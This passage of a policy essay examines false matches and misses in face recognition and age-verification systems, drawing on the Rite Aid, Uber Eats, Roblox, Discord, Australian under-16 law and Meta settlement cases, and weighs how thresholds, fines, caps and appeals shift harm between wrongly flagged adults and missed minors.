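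The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of pictures, many of them blurred stills from security cameras or photos from employees' phones. When the software reported a match, it alerted employees, who followed customers around the store, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

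The FTC counted thousands of false matches by Rite Aid's system. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 stores, all for the same watchlist picture. Staff in one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The complaint also alleges that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it and did not track how often it was wrong. The company disputed the allegations and described the technology as a pilot.

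Rite Aid accepted an order that banned it for five years from using face recognition for security and required it to delete the pictures and any software it had developed from them. The order did not require the company to pay the customers whom staff had accused. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the ban was due to expire.

### A courier locked out of work

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, had to take selfies to confirm his identity in the app. Microsoft's face recognition software compared each selfie with his stored photo. In 2021, Uber removed his account, citing "continued mismatches", and he lost the work.

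The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a British public body that helped fund his case, said he had no effective way to challenge the decision. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed his case and that the automated check was not the reason he lost access. Manjang later got his account back, and in March 2024 he accepted a financial settlement before the employment tribunal's final hearing. Uber did not admit that its software was biased.

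In the Detroit, Rite Aid and Uber cases, the organisation that acted on the label answered for the harm, and the software supplier did not. An organisation that buys a monitor therefore has a reason to measure the monitor's errors, but Rite Aid used its monitor for eight years without doing so.

### Age checks that fail in both directions

In January 2026, the games platform Roblox began requiring an age check from everyone who wanted to chat. Software estimated each user's age from a video selfie and assigned them to an age band. Users could chat mostly with people in the same or a neighbouring band. Wired reported that the software had placed a 23-year-old in the band for ages 16 to 17 and an 18-year-old in the band for ages 13 to 15. Roblox acknowledged that some children were placed in the over-21 band because their parents had completed the check for them. Sellers on eBay offered accounts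 that had already passed the check.

When the rule separates age groups, an underestimate can be a false alarm and a miss at once. A 23-year-old mistaken for a teenager can no longer talk to other adults, but can enter teenagers' chats that the rule was supposed to keep adults out of. Roblox let users correct their age with an identity document and let parents correct a child's, but an adult who meant harm would have no reason to report the mistake.

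Checking identity documents to correct a false alarm can also expose the same person to a longer-lasting harm. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had got into a system used by its outside customer support. Photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents may have been exposed. Many of these users had sent in a passport or driving licence to appeal a decision that they were too young. Discord cut off the supplier's access, informed the authorities and wrote to the people affected, but it cannot take back any photos the intruders copied.

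### Australia's under-16 law

Australia holds platforms responsible for missing underage users. Since 10 December 2025, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and seven other platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, can seek large fines from a platform that doesn't. No comparable fine applies to a platform that wrongly shuts out a 17-year-old, although eSafety asks platforms in its guidance to offer a review of wrong decisions.

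The first compliance report, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), describes two practices that made misses more likely. Some platforms invited users who had already declared an age under 16 to take an age check. In some cases, they also let these users repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. Face-based age estimates are wrong more often near the limit, so platforms that offered face-based checks to 14- and 15-year-olds would have known that many were likely to get "a false 16+ outcome", in the regulator's words, quoted by Biometric Update.

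Rintoul reports in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* that one app allowed 24 attempts a day. If a 15-year-old had a 10 per cent chance of passing each time and the errors were random, 24 attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once. The chance would be lower if the software tended to repeat its error for the same face. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that eSafety objected to platforms repeating the same check when they could have moved users to a more robust one.

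Misreading explains only part of the failure, because half of Australian children faced no age check in the first three months, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. Account ownership among under-16s fell by just over 10 per cent in that time. The regulator, eSafety, found in its evaluation that 81.5 per cent were still using the platforms after three months, and says weak age checks were the main reason given for children keeping or reopening accounts. It also found that fewer children felt left out without social media (36.3 per cent, down from 43.3).

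The 85 per cent figure, from a British Medical Journal study, needs more care. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes the participants as 12 to 17 years old, and the law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to have accounts.

Enforcement has been slow. In March 2026, the regulator, eSafety, named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* and said it was still gathering evidence for possible enforcement action. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that by 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, expected all five to face the Federal Court, but the regulator had not yet filed a case.

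Reports differ on the maximum fine. It began at A$49.5 million, the figure ABC News still gave in November. *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, from the Prime Minister of Australia, set out the government's plan to double it to A$99 million. *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, says the government has already doubled it, to A$109.2 million. Australian law sets fines in units whose value rises from time to time, which may explain the extra A$10.2 million. The regulator can also now demand documents from platforms and summon current and former employees for questioning.

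On 3 November, the High Court began hearing two challenges to the law, one from Reddit and one from a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project. Both cases raise the right to political communication, and Reddit's also raises privacy. The regulator's evaluation continues, with further rounds of data collection scheduled 12 and 24 months after the start (eSafety, 2026).

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in August that it had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. Stanciuc reports that Meta's software looks for clues such as birthday parties or school grades in posts and captions. The total does not show how many of the account holders were under 16. If one removal in 20 were wrong, about 37,500 people would have lost an account they were entitled to.

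### What the Meta settlement caps

In the United States, an August 2026 settlement goes further and sets numerical limits on errors. Meta reached it with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, who had accused the company of harming young users. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay up to about $17 billion. A federal judge approved the deal with 29 of the states the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas reached a separate agreement that brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

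Press reports said that Meta may pass no more than 3 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 and 10 per cent of those aged 16 to 17 as adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has reprinted the clause, and it is more complicated. As the text in EFF (2026) shows, the caps depend on who developed the method:

| Method and deadline | Ages 13–15 passed as adults | Ages 16–17 passed as adults |
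|---|---|---|
| Commercially available, after one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, after one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, after two years | 5% | 10% |

The reported figures are therefore correct for methods that Meta could buy, and for any of its own that work the same way. For its other methods, the cap for the younger group never falls below 5 per cent. (EFF's summary gives 3 per cent for both, but the clause sets 5.) The rates also exclude "method circumvention", so a 15-year-old who passes by using an older brother's face would presumably not count.

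The settlement calls these misses "false positives". It sets no cap on false alarms, in which a check labels an adult as a minor. Meta only has to give those adults a clear way to appeal, decide in a timely manner and explain the decision.

An adult whom Facebook or Instagram mistakes for a teenager gets a teenager's restrictions. Teenagers' accounts can only use messaging between midnight and 6 a.m. and are limited to two hours a day, with an exception for long videos. They also cannot see some material about sex and drugs, and EFF fears that this will extend to information about reproductive health. A linked parent can loosen the restrictions, but that is little help to a 30-year-old. New users whose age has not been assessed within 14 days are also treated as teenagers, with some differences for those who say they are adults.

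Reactions to the agreement differ over which error matters more. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, welcomed its "robust age assurance" (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, welcomed the new tools for families but objected that every user would face invasive age checks (Fortune, 2026).

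According to the California Attorney General's summary, an independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta must also test its methods every year. Those tests could measure false alarms as well as misses, but Meta would not break the agreement if false alarms were common.

Meta would prefer to share the responsibility. In its response to the Australian law, it asked for a single age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which in practice means Apple or Google. The settlement already requires Meta to consider such signals. With a shared signal, people would submit fewer selfies and copies of their documents. But if the phone wrongly labeled someone a minor, every app would treat them as one, though a single successful appeal could correct the error everywhere.

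### What the EU requires of biometric systems

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions, but the Act sets no numerical limit on either error. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and override it. These duties apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance without their taking part).

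For that use, Article 14 also bars the organisation running the system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police and border work where the law considers this disproportionate. Two reviewers would probably have spared some Rite Aid customers an accusation. They would help less with close resemblances like the one in Detroit, where the second viewer repeated the software's mistake. Detroit's own rule, which requires other evidence, addresses that problem more directly.

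The Act does not bind people who use AI for purely private purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the host of a house party. If a bar ran the drinks robot and its camera recognised customers from across the room, two employees might have to confirm that a customer was Clara before the robot acted on the match, which could take as long as serving the drink themselves.

Other parts of the monitor may not count as high-risk. The list leaves out checks that only confirm a claimed identity, like the courier's selfies. It is unclear whether the list covers age estimation. It includes systems that infer "sensitive or protected" attributes from biometric data, and EU law forbids some age discrimination, but the Act's preamble links this entry to categories such as ethnic origin, health and religion. If the entry covers only categories like these, software that takes Ben for an adult would not be high-risk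 on this ground.

One provision, Article 15, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. For example, a robot's camera errors might lead it to stop visiting a group of customers, so it never collects the evidence that would correct those errors.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including the biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A separate EU law on platform work could help couriers sooner. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Britain is outside the EU, so a courier in Manjang's position could not rely on it, and Uber says humans reviewed his case anyway.

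### Do penalties for misses produce false alarms?

Australia fines platforms for misses, and the Meta settlement caps only misses. Critics argue that rules like these push operators to treat more adults as minors, because an operator penalized only for misses will raise the age threshold until misses are rare.

The earlier bell-curve model, with an average error of 3.08 years and no bias, shows what the Meta caps would require of a face-based check. The table assumes that minors are spread evenly across each age range and that adults have just had their birthday.

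| Threshold | Ages 13–15 who pass | Ages 16–17 who pass | 20-year-olds flagged | 25-year-olds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19% | 40% | 30% | 3% |
| 20 | 8% | 22% | 50% | 10% |
| 22 | 3% | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 2% | 90% | 50% |

A threshold of about 22 meets both stricter caps. At that threshold, Meta would comply even though the check would label seven in ten 20-year-olds as minors. Real software makes large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, so it might need a higher threshold. Meta can also use other information, such as how long an account has existed, which would keep many adults from being labeled as minors.

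However, the cap gives Meta no reason to raise the threshold beyond 22. False alarms hurt an operator, because adults who lose access after midnight spend less time on the service, and some leave. So the argument is right that the cap pushes the threshold up, but a company that wants to keep its users will choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the cap.

With a fine instead of a cap, the result depends on how likely the operator is to pay it. Rijo gives figures from NIST's test for one supplier: raising the buffer threshold from 25 to 31 cut its miss rate from 2.9 to 0.3 per cent and increased the share of adults it wrongly challenged from 8.2 to 19.9 per cent. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors. The higher threshold stops about 2.6 more minors and challenges about 105 more adults. An operator that cares only about cost will therefore make the change if preventing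 one miss is worth more to it than avoiding about 40 challenges. (The miss rates are NIST's weighted totals, which are less reliable than its rates for single ages, so the 40 is only a rough figure.)

Australia's first year does not support the simple version of the argument. The law penalised platforms only for missing children, yet misses remained common, and some platforms invited children to try again. No platform had paid a fine, and each child who stayed was still a user. That could change now that the regulator has more powers and is preparing a court case. If the critics are right, platforms should wrongly block more adults and older teenagers as a fine becomes more likely. Testing this requires a count of those wrongly blocked, but the Australian findings so far cover only children and their parents.

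Operators could not meet caps on both errors by setting a threshold alone. If a regulator allowed 10 per cent misses for ages 16 to 17 and 10 per cent false alarms for every adult age, a threshold of 22 in the bell-curve model would meet the second cap only for adults of about 27 and over. For younger adults, the operator would need better software or a second source of information, such as a document. A cap on false alarms would force operators to pay for that second source, whereas the present rules let them leave adults wrongly flagged as under age to appeal.

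### What an appeal can repair

Supporters of the one-sided rules can fairly reply that a refused adult can appeal and get the service back a little later, but nobody can undo what a child has already seen or suffered. If the worst outcome of a false alarm is a delay, a rule that accepts many false alarms to prevent one miss may be reasonable.

The reply depends on appeals working, and there is little evidence that they do. In the documented cases, Manjang waited about three years for a settlement and Williams more than four. Both had help from a national organisation and a case that attracted attention, so their waits are probably a poor guide to an ordinary appeal, which may be faster or may never get an answer. The Meta settlement requires a "timely" decision but sets no deadline in days and no minimum standard of accuracy.

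Even a good appeals process helps only the people who use it. If a check wrongly flags 70 per cent of 20-year-olds, half of those flagged appeal, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed, then 38.5 per cent of all 20-year-olds are still wrongly flagged. A regulator assessing the harm of false alarms would have to measure this final figure, because the high success rate of appeals leaves out everyone who never appealed.

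The people who can't appeal are often those with the fewest alternatives. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, many of them children. Rijo lists other ways to prove age that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, accepts, such as credit cards, banking records and checks with a mobile phone company. These help an adult who has left a passport at home, but someone with no documents may well have no credit card or bank account either. Australia's law addresses part of the problem. Platforms must offer a reasonable alternative to government identification and destroy the data once they have checked a person's age, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Social media reforms to protect our kids online pass Parliament*.

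Some false alarms also can't be reversed. The Discord users lost control of their documents because they appealed, and a ruling in their favour couldn't restore it. An arrest or a public accusation harms the person before they can object. The claim that false alarms only cause delay is much more accurate for a refused drink or a locked account than for a police search, and it shouldn't be used to justify both kinds of intervention.

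A miss can also be partly reversed. Under the settlement, Meta must keep looking for users who have probably got around a check and ask them to take another. A 15-year-old who passed as an adult in March may be back in a teenage account by May. But the second check can't undo any harm done in between, so the supporters' argument still has force where a single exposure can do serious harm.

An appeal also has to avoid creating new misses. Letting flagged users repeat the same selfie check helps adults who were wrongly flagged, but children can also pass if they try often enough. The settlement therefore requires limits on the number of attempts.

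With an agent that learns, an appeal would also have to correct the agent's training. If Anna shows her passport and the host pours her wine, she will need to appeal again at the next party unless the host also retrains the robot with the corrected label.
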